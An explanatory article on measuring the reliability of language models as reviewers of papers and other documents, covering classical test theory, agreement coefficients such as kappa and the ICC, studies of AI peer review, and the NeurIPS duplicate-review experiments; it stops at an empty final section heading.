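# Test-retest and inter-rater reliability of language models as document reviewers

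## What reliability means for a reviewer of documents

Reliability is the share of variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the things scored rather than measurement error. Psychologists developed the idea for tests and human raters, but it also applies to AI reviewers. An AI reviewer is a language model, together with its prompt and settings, that reads a document and returns a score, category or decision. People now use AI reviewers on research papers, clinical trials, exam essays and legal documents, and some researchers report that these systems judge more consistently than humans.

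Consistency in a reviewer can mean several things. Suppose an AI reviewer rates a manuscript 6 out of 10, and a rerun (a new, independent review by the same model with the same prompt, settings and document) gives 8. Two people rate the same manuscript 4 and 8. The gap between the model's scores reflects test-retest reliability, or how closely one reviewer agrees with itself, while the gap between the people's scores reflects inter-rater reliability, or how closely different reviewers agree. Each person read the manuscript only once, so some of the gap between them may come from each person's own inconsistency. How well the model agrees with the people and what score the manuscript deserves are separate questions. None of these questions can be settled with one manuscript, because reliability is a property of scores across many documents.

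Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, collected pairs of ratings from six AI models on 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the model and its instructions, the two ratings of a paper differed in 5 to 38 percent of cases, and the average difference never exceeded 0.81 points. Ratings differed far more between models, with Claude Haiku 5.5 giving the papers an average of 3.95 and Gemini 3.8 Flash giving them 8.08.

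### How a language model reviews a document

A review can end in a number (an essay mark, a paper rating), a category (low or high risk of bias in a clinical trial) or a decision such as accept or reject. The decision often comes from applying a cut-off to a score. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts a rating of 3 or 4 on ICLR's four-point scale as an accept. Leysen and colleagues instead simulate a conference that accepts the top-rated 27.4 percent of papers, so whether a paper is accepted depends on how it ranks against the others.

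A language model writes its score as text, generating one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually with an element of chance, which is one reason why reruns differ. In Guo's set-up, the model receives the official review form and the main text of the paper, and fills in three sub-scores, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, a rating and a confidence score. Leysen and colleagues asked their language models either for a rating alone or for a written review followed by a rating. When they asked for the rating alone, at low reasoning effort, most of the models typically produced no intermediate reasoning, so they wrote the rating immediately after reading the paper.

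Studies also obtain ratings in other ways. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer yes or no to ten checklist items for each short answer it marked, and counted the yeses. Jev, one of the six models in the ICLR experiment, generates no text and returns a probability for each level of the rating scale. The experimenters converted those probabilities into ratings in two ways. Taking the most likely level gave at most six distinct ratings, while averaging the levels, weighted by their probabilities, gave 111. A small shift in the probabilities changes the average but often leaves the most likely level the same, so ratings based on the most likely level can look more stable even though both kinds come from the same output.

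### Use at conferences

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest official trial so far, held at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organisers attached one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system checked each paper for errors in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then drafted, criticised and revised a review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read them alongside at least two human reviews when deciding which papers went forward.

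A survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three; for example, they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Only 13.8 percent of the responding committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

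Unofficial use is widespread too. ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, and assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5 percent of respondents under that policy said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used one anyway. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed the 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21 percent of them as AI-generated. ICLR reviews include ratings, so the models' scores probably did reach the people making decisions there.

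### The true-score model

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of reliability, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the score somebody observes. T, the true score, is the average that would emerge over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement, and E is whatever pushed this particular score away from that average. By construction E averages zero, and the theory assumes that it is uncorrelated with T. The variance of the observed scores across documents is then the sum of two parts, Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability is the first part as a fraction of the whole:

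reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Nobody observes T directly, but two measurements of the same documents are enough to estimate the ratio. The first run is X₁ = T + E₁ and the second is X₂ = T + E₂. If the errors are uncorrelated with T and with each other, the runs share only T, so their covariance equals Var(T). If both runs also have the same variance, dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation between the runs, which equals the reliability.

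A human reviewer can't provide the endless independent repetitions that define T, because a person remembers the first reading. An AI reviewer comes close, since a fresh session has no memory of the last one, and anyone willing to pay for a hundred reruns can estimate T for a given paper quite well. But T is then the average opinion of that model under that prompt, which may differ from the paper's merit. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) cautions against assuming that each paper has a single objectively correct score, and the classical model does not require one.

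Reliability depends on both the reviewer and the set of documents being reviewed. If a reviewer's errors have a variance of 1 and the papers' true scores have a variance of 3, its reliability is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the same reviewer scores only borderline papers, whose true scores have a variance of 0.5, its reliability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, even though its error variance is still 1.

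Zhu shows how much a reliability coefficient for an AI reviewer can depend on the spread in quality among the answers it marks. The paper treats the marked answer as the examinee, the rubric as the test and the model as the scorer. It uses KR-20, which measures internal consistency, roughly whether the yes-or-no items of a checklist rank the answers alike. In simulation, with the scorer's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. On the actual answers, it was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free ones, so the value of 0.52 is not evidence that the model scored unreliably.

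### Test-retest, inter-rater and parallel-forms reliability

The meaning of error in a reliability study depends on what changes between the two measurements. Test-retest reliability is one reviewer's agreement with itself when it judges the same documents again, which for an AI reviewer means rerunning the model. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different reviewers judging the same documents, which for AI means giving the documents to another model. Parallel-forms reliability comes from educational testing, where examiners write two versions of an exam meant to measure the same thing equally well. For an AI reviewer, the rubric corresponds to the exam, so the nearest equivalent is a reworded prompt that asks for the same judgement.

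| Change between the two reviews | Kind of reliability | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | Test-retest | Chance variation within one reviewer |
| A different model | Inter-rater | Chance variation, plus lasting differences between reviewers |
| A reworded prompt | Parallel-forms | Chance variation, plus sensitivity to wording |

The same habit can count as T or E, depending on what is being compared. If a model always marks down papers without a mathematical proof, the habit recurs in every rerun, so it counts as T and goes unnoticed. When that model is compared with one that lacks the habit, the difference counts as E. This is why a reviewer normally agrees with itself more than with anyone else, and why a high test-retest figure is little evidence of the other two kinds of reliability. Zhu warns in particular against using repeated runs of one prompt to argue that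 a model's decisions do not depend on how the instruction is phrased.

Rewordings are only loosely analogous to parallel forms. Two forms are strictly parallel only if they give every document the same true score with the same amount of error, so a rewording that shifts the emphasis from soundness to novelty produces a different test. Whether a given rewording is harmless is an empirical question. Researchers measure all these kinds of agreement with coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation.

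### Reliability and validity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. A reviewer that gives every paper a 6 would match itself perfectly on reruns, and two copies of it would never disagree, but its scores carry no information about the papers. Its reliability under the true-score formula is undefined, because with no variation in the scores the ratio is zero divided by zero. If the reviewer occasionally gives a different score at random, Var(T) is still zero but Var(E) is not, so reliability is 0 even though nearly all the reruns match.

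Some current models come close to this. Guo gave 24 ICLR 2027 submissions to twenty models, and two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2. On a separate set of papers with known decisions, these two models' ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. Across all twenty models, 473 of 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 human ratings of the same papers. When Guo asked the two GPT models to place each paper in a percentile of all submissions, their answers did separate accepted from rejected papers better than chance, so part of the problem was how they used the four-point scale.

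The pattern also appears outside peer review. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two models scored messages from group discussions. On some criteria, such as respect for groups, their scores were very often identical but had a low intraclass correlation, because both models gave most messages the same score.

A reviewer can also be fully reliable and still invalid. For example, one that scored papers by page count would give them widely different scores and reproduce every score exactly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give a comparable example in *Reliability without Validity*. A model that always prefers the first of two answers would have perfect test-retest reliability. They call such reliability necessary but not sufficient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, uses the phrase "consistency, not correctness" to describe the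 reproducibility of a model's scores.

Reliability limits how strongly a reviewer's scores can correlate with any outside standard. Under the assumptions of classical test theory, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, which is also the correlation between observed and true scores. If a reviewer's reliability is 0.49, its scores can correlate with later citations, or any other outside measure, at 0.70 at most.

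### The claim that AI reviewers are more consistent

In *APRES*, a Meta paper about a system that revises manuscripts, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluation by language models can be "significantly more consistent" than human peer review. They base this on an experiment that compares disagreement between models with disagreement between human conference committees. They want models to assist human reviewers rather than review papers fully automatically, and a steadier signal of quality is a large part of the appeal. Participants at AAAI-26 had a similar impression. In the written comments that Biswas and colleagues classified, objectivity and consistency relative to humans was among the five most frequent points of praise. However, each paper had only one AI review, so nobody in that survey could compare it with a rerun.

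Baumann and colleagues see the agreement among AI reviewers as a defect, because several reviewers are worth having when they notice different things. In their simulations, AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more closely than human reviews did. AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. The low correlation with human scores does not prove the models wrong, because human scores also contain plenty of error, which lowers any correlation with them. Together, though, the two figures fit the worry, easily stated in terms of the true-score model, that models may share habits that look like reliability.

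A fair comparison of models and people has to measure the same kind of reliability in both. Comparing a model's agreement with its own reruns (test-retest reliability) to the agreement between two people (inter-rater reliability) would tend to make the people look less reliable, even if each of them was at least as consistent as the model.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) claims that AI reviews are better than human ones, which is different from claiming that they are more consistent. The study used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission, and the 134 human reviews of those papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once under the human reviewers' guidelines and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the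 AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which was which. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

The study produced only one AI review per paper in each condition, so it cannot measure test-retest reliability. Even if the AI review was better for every paper, a second run could reach a different assessment. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, also disputes the quality claim, objecting that one AI model judged another's work and that editors who have not read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers cannot assess the scientific depth of a review. King and Worthington had partly anticipated the first objection and, as a check, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. This addresses a preference for a certain kind of prose, but the two models could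 still favor the same content in a review.

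## The coefficients that measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of documents on which two reviewers give the same answer. It works for any set of categories, but it also counts agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 25 of the same 100 papers, and 12 papers are on both lists. They agree on 74 papers, the 12 both accept and the 62 both reject, but they would agree on 62.5 on average if each picked 25 at random.

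| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| A rejects | 13 | 62 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 12 + 62 = 74 of the 100 papers, so their agreement is 0.74. If each had instead accepted 25 papers at random, both would accept a given paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and both would reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Their expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625.

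### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for chance in 1960, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many coefficients that grew out of it. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of documents on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. To find p_e, multiply the two reviewers' rates of using each category and add up the products. In the example, kappa is (0.74 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.31, so the reviewers cover about 31 percent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

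Kappa suits two reviewers who sort the same documents into unordered categories. It treats every disagreement as equally serious, and it depends heavily on how common each category is.

### The base-rate problem

If acceptance is rare, with each reviewer accepting 5 of 100 papers and only one paper accepted by both, the reviewers agree on that paper and on 91 rejections. Agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.92, but chance agreement rises more, to 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa falls to 0.16. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use the same 95-to-5 split in *Rating Roulette* to point out that 90 percent observed agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

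High agreement can also go with a high kappa. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of statistics notes, gives the answers of 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who were asked twice, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview, whether they had ever smoked. The two answers matched for 91.5 percent of the children, almost the same figure as for the reviewers who accept 5 papers each. But about two-thirds of the children said yes, so chance agreement was only 57 percent, and kappa is 0.80.

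The reviewers who rarely accept papers might be worse, since they share one acceptance in five, whereas the first pair shared 12 in 25. A fairer comparison uses the same reviewers and changes only the papers. Suppose 25 of 100 papers are strong, and each reviewer independently accepts two-thirds of the strong papers and one-ninth of the weak ones. On average, their decisions reproduce the first table almost exactly. If the same reviewers, with the same acceptance rates for strong and weak papers, then receive a pool with only 5 strong papers in 100, their agreement rises to 0.79 and their kappa falls to 0.12.

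This dependence on how common the categories are is the base-rate problem. In this set-up, if T is a paper's probability of acceptance, kappa equals Var(T)/Var(X), the reliability in the true-score model. It falls for the same reason that reliability falls when a reviewer sees only borderline papers. Some researchers regard this dependence as a defect of kappa, but the low kappa correctly describes how little we can learn about these papers from the decisions, and is not a measure of the reviewers' skill. Because kappa depends on acceptance rates, kappas from two conferences with very different rates are not directly comparable.

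### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that is less sensitive to rare categories. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

p_e = [Σ π_k (1 − π_k)] / (q − 1)

Here q is the number of categories and π_k is the share of both reviewers' combined ratings that falls in category k. The reasoning is that reviewers guess only on documents they find hard to classify, and that a lopsided split between categories suggests few documents are hard. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, sets out the criticisms of kappa that motivate alternatives like this one.

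In the first example, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the coefficient is 0.58. When each reviewer accepts only 5 papers, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 rises to 0.91, while kappa is 0.16. AC1 avoids the collapse, but it is also high for random decisions. Two reviewers who each picked 5 papers by separate lotteries would agree on 90.5 percent of papers on average, which gives an AC1 of almost 0.90. A high AC1 on a task with a rare category is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can recognise that category.

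### Ordered scales and missing ratings

Most review forms use an ordered scale, on which a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Cohen dealt with this in *Weighted kappa* (1968), which gives partial credit for near misses. In terms of disagreement, the formula is

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

where o_ij is the share of documents that the first reviewer rates i and the second rates j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that combination. Linear weights use the distance |i − j| and quadratic weights use (i − j)². On a four-point scale, quadratic weights make a gap of three points count nine times as much as a gap of one. If every disagreement has the same penalty, the formula gives ordinary kappa. The weakness is that the analyst chooses the weights, and the same ratings can produce quite different values under different choices.

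Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two reviewers and with missing ratings. That suits conferences, where each paper goes to a different handful of people. It compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same document, and D_e is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the usual distances. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. For ordered categories, it is the square of the number of ratings between the two values, with each rating at either value counted as half.

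For the table of 100 papers, alpha is 0.31, the same as kappa to two decimals. The two coefficients differ more when one reviewer is more lenient than the other, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own acceptance rate, while alpha pools the ratings and so counts the difference in leniency as disagreement. Alpha has the same base-rate problem as kappa. Its distance for ordered categories also depends on how often reviewers used each score, so a 3 against a 4 can count for more in one dataset than in another.

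Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales. It uses agreement weights a_kl, which are 1 for an exact match and smaller for a near miss. The observed agreement becomes Σ a_kl o_kl, and the chance term becomes

p_e = [Σ a_kl / (q(q − 1))] × Σ π_k (1 − π_k)

where the first sum covers every pair of categories. AC2 resists the effect of rare categories as AC1 does, but it can also be high for reviewers who share no information, and it depends on the chosen weights.

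### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in scores that lies between documents. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe three forms for a single rating. The two that matter most when the same reviewers score every document differ in how they treat leniency:

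ICC for consistency = σ²_doc / (σ²_doc + σ²_err)

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²_doc / (σ²_doc + σ²_rev + σ²_err)

σ²_doc is the variance between documents, σ²_rev is the variance between the reviewers' average scores, and σ²_err is everything left over. The third form, called one-way, suits designs in which each document has its own set of reviewers, so that leniency is inseparable from other error. Researchers estimate the variances from the data with an analysis of variance.

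The following scores for ten papers show the difference. Reviewer B gives every paper one point less than reviewer A does. Reviewer C scores the papers twice and gives only 5s and 6s.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Reviewer C, first run | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
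| Reviewer C, second run | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A and B never give a paper the same score, so their percent agreement is zero. Their Pearson correlation and their ICC for consistency are both 1, because a constant difference between reviewers does not affect either. The variance between papers is 2.5, and the variance between the reviewers' averages, 5.5 and 4.5, is 0.5. The ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83.

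The appropriate form depends on how the scores are used to make a decision. If one reviewer scores every paper and the conference accepts the top three, it accepts the same papers whether the reviewer is A or B. If it instead accepts every paper that scores 6 or more, it accepts five papers with A as the reviewer and three with B. The shift also matters when some papers go to A and others to B. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all the forms, because a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that some reviewers are systematically harsher than others.

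Studies often rely on correlation anyway. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed questionnaires for cancer patients and found that 18 of the 29 studies with continuous scores calculated a correlation but no ICC. None of the studies that used an ICC reported which of the ten available versions they used. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on the best formula for test-retest studies.

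Language models show the same gap between correlation and agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human raters. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human ratings, but only 27 of the 36 also reached a human level of agreement on kappa. A constant shift in scores, like reviewer B's, is one way a model can pass the correlation test and fail the kappa test.

### One reviewer or an average of several

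Averaging several ratings cancels some of their errors, so an average is more reliable than one rating. For the average of k reviewers who all score the same documents, the error variance shrinks by a factor of k:

ICC for the average (consistency) = σ²_doc / (σ²_doc + σ²_err / k)

For absolute agreement, σ²_rev shrinks by the same factor. If single ratings have an ICC of 0.40, the average of three reaches 0.67. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, where volunteers judged recordings of emotional speech, the same ratings had an ICC of 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of many. The larger figure is relevant only if people will use the average, so it is of little use for judging the reliability of reviews of a conference paper with three reviewers, or of an AI reviewer that runs once.

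An ICC also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 means as much as going from 7 to 8. Like kappa, it depends on how much the documents differ.

### Restricted score range

Reviewer C in the table gives nine of the ten papers the same score in both runs, but the ICC between the runs is only 0.64. If reviewer A had rerun the review and changed one score by one point, the exact match would also be 90 percent, but the ICC would be about 0.98. The same one-point change lowers the ICC more for C because C's scores hardly vary, which makes one point a large part of the total variation.

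The problem shows up in the ICC here only because C scored one paper differently in its second run. If the two runs had matched exactly, the ICC would be 1, even though C's first run gives different scores to the two papers in only 9 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten papers, compared with 41 for A. A reliability coefficient can't show how finely a reviewer separates papers, so studies also need to report the distribution of scores. This matters in practice because some current models use only two points of a conference's rating scale.

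*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests models that judge how AI agents use software tools. When the judges saw the correct answer, pairs of them agreed 79.1 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the correct answer, agreement rose to 92.6 percent and kappa to 0.559. The paper attributes the increase to the prompt, which compressed the judges' verdicts, rather than to genuine consensus. Solving the kappa formula for p_e supports this explanation, because it shows that chance agreement rose from about 0.64 to about 0.83. Correcting for chance removed only part of the increase, so a higher kappa does not necessarily mean that judges have become better at telling good work from bad.

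### Exact match and kappa for 21 models

Norman and colleagues tested for position bias and also compared the verdicts of 21 models with human labels on three benchmarks. In MT-Bench, a judge sees two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or calls a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs with an objectively correct answer, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one response is preferred.

On MT-Bench, the models' exact match with the human labels ranged from 79 to 85 percent, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with an exact match of 84.9 percent. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance. They argue that with three equally common labels, chance agreement is about one-third, so an exact match of 80 to 85 percent corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

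With chance agreement of one-third, the formula gives an exact match of 0.85 a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, not 0.48. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 0.71. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it, as the example of rare acceptances shows.

Ties help explain the gap between exact match and kappa. Norman and colleagues exclude from exact match every comparison that people called a tie, which leaves two labels. If people use each label half the time, chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, however the model answers. For a model that always picks a winner, kappa on those items would be 2p − 1, where p is the exact match, so kappa would be lower than exact match by 1 − p. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a kappa of about 0.70. The reported 0.511 must therefore come from a different set of items, almost certainly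 one that includes the ties.

We can check this with the other benchmarks. The last column below shows the average gap expected from chance alone if the two remaining labels were equally common.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Average gap between exact match and kappa | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 38.6 points | 16.9 points |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 23.7 points | 20.9 points |
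| RewardBench | 91.2% | 10.2 points | 8.8 points |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but for less than half of it on MT-Bench, where people often declare ties.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports exact match and kappa on the same 400 MT-Bench items, including 97 that people called ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human label on 66 percent of the items, with a kappa of 0.455. For the same model, Norman and colleagues report nearly the same kappa, 0.447, but an exact match of 82.9 percent. Ties may explain the difference in exact match. In Soumik's data, Gemini called only 12 ties, so at least 252 of its 264 matches came from the 303 items where people picked a winner. Leaving out the human ties would raise its exact match from 66 percent to between 83 and 87 percent. In this comparison, chance explains about 21 points of the gap and ties about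 17. Together with the table, this suggests that each accounts for roughly half.

Other studies show how much ties affect raw agreement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time with ties included and 85 percent without them. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports a larger increase for GPT-4o on questions in Southeast Asian languages, from 64.9 percent with ties to 91.3 percent without them.

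The difference affects how to interpret a kappa near 0.5. When people call a tie and a model picks a winner, their disagreement is not due to chance. But much of it may be about when to call a tie, and a model could get that threshold wrong while still being good at recognising the better answer. A "borderline" category could produce the same pattern in document review.

The human labels also limit how high the models' kappas can go. In the 2023 study, people agreed with each other in only 63 to 67 percent of cases when ties were included. With the mix of labels in Soumik's sample, that rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.43 to 0.50, about the same as many of the models reach. Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of 0.478 between people on MT-Bench. They contrast it with a human accuracy of 82.7 percent and attribute the difference to chance, but that accuracy figure compares each judge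 with the majority human vote. Most of their items had only two human votes, so a person's own vote may well have counted towards the majority, which would raise the accuracy for a reason other than chance.

Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa next to exact match is still sound, provided that both are calculated on the same items. Their results also show that one benchmark reveals little about a judge. The gap between the highest and lowest model kappas is 0.135 on MT-Bench and 0.604 on JudgeBench, where they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

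### Where the verbal labels come from

Papers often translate these coefficients into words. The most common labels for kappa come from a 1977 article by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists them as "slight" for 0.01 to 0.20, "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary. Under this scheme, when the two reviewers move from a pool with 25 strong papers to one with 5, their agreement drops from "fair" to "slight" even though the way they review hasn't changed.

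The labels for ICC values also vary. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, the guideline by Koo and Li counts values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* uses a different source, which already counts 0.75 as excellent. The Bangla speech study attributes a third set of cut-offs to Koo and Li. Its single-rater ICC of 0.751 would be excellent under those cut-offs, but the study calls it good.

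No cut-off is right for every purpose, because what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, another set of statistics notes, makes this point about kappa, and Liljequist and colleagues make it about the ICC. *Judge's Verdict* avoids fixed labels in its second test by comparing each model with the kappa between human raters on the same items, which averaged 0.801.

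A coefficient can also be used to estimate how many decisions would change if the scoring were repeated. Suppose a conference accepts the top quarter of papers based on one score each, and the scores are normally distributed. With a reliability of 0.75, which is "good" or "excellent" depending on the guideline, a second independent round of scoring would replace about 36 percent of the accepted papers. At 0.9, it would still replace about 23 percent.

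## How well human peer reviewers agree

The claim that AI reviewers are more consistent than people depends on how reliable human reviewers are on the same task. In scientific peer review, researchers usually estimate this reliability by comparing the scores that different reviewers gave the same document. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has also run two experiments in which a sample of papers went through its entire review process twice, with different people each time.

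### The NeurIPS experiments

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, which the two ran as programme chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. They split the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers and guide each paper to a decision, by hand so that both groups covered the same fields. Each group reviewed the 170 papers independently, and each paper's authors replied separately to each set of reviews. A paper was accepted if either group accepted it. The area chairs knew which papers were being reviewed twice, but the reviewers didn't.

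The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The chairs again chose 10 percent of submissions at random, but formed a new pair of committees for each paper. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split these people between two copies of the paper. Nobody on either committee knew about the experiment, and the copies carried ID numbers from withdrawn submissions so that they would not stand out. Submitting authors learned of the experiment just before they saw their reviews.

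| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement between the committees | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random committees | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The drop in disagreement from 25.9 percent in 2014 to 23.0 percent in 2021 doesn't show that reviewing improved. The 2014 sample is small, and the 2021 figure counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these papers out and reports 203 disagreements on 764 papers, or 26.6 percent. Beygelzimer and colleagues kept them in because authors are more likely to withdraw a paper when its reviews are bad.

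For 50 of the duplicated papers, authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher average score. This may help explain why the committees accepted 22.7 percent of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8 percent of the others.

### How 23 percent becomes half

Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25 percent of papers, and Lawrence predicted 20 percent. The median guess on a forecasting site was about 30 percent. The actual disagreement rate was roughly what people expected. But the same result also meant that about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee, which surprised the community.

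In 2021, both figures describe the same 203 papers. As a share of all 882 papers, they make up 23 percent. The two committees made 206 and 195 acceptances, 401 in total, and each disputed paper accounts for exactly one of them. So 203 of the 401 acceptances, or 50.6 percent, were papers that the other committee did not accept. If the committees disagree on a share d of the papers and accept a share a on average, then

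share of acceptances that the other committee does not make = d / (2a)

which here is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227) = 0.506. There are far more rejections than acceptances, so the same 203 papers make up only 14.9 percent of the papers that a committee turned down.

If two committees each accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent of them, and each would reject 77.3 percent of the papers the other accepted. On both measures, the real committees were a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, which also measures how far agreement exceeds chance, is 0.34 for the 2021 decisions and 0.33 for the 2014 decisions. Without the withdrawn papers, the 2021 kappa is 0.31.

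The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, which is 8 percent better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues also checked what would happen if the conference accepted the rejected papers that area chairs had marked as near misses. The acceptance rate would rise to 34.4 percent and the share of disputed acceptances would fall to 42.7 percent, but the improvement over chance would stay at 35 percent. They conclude that being more selective would make the conference more arbitrary, but being less selective would not make it much less arbitrary.

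### The reliability of one reviewer

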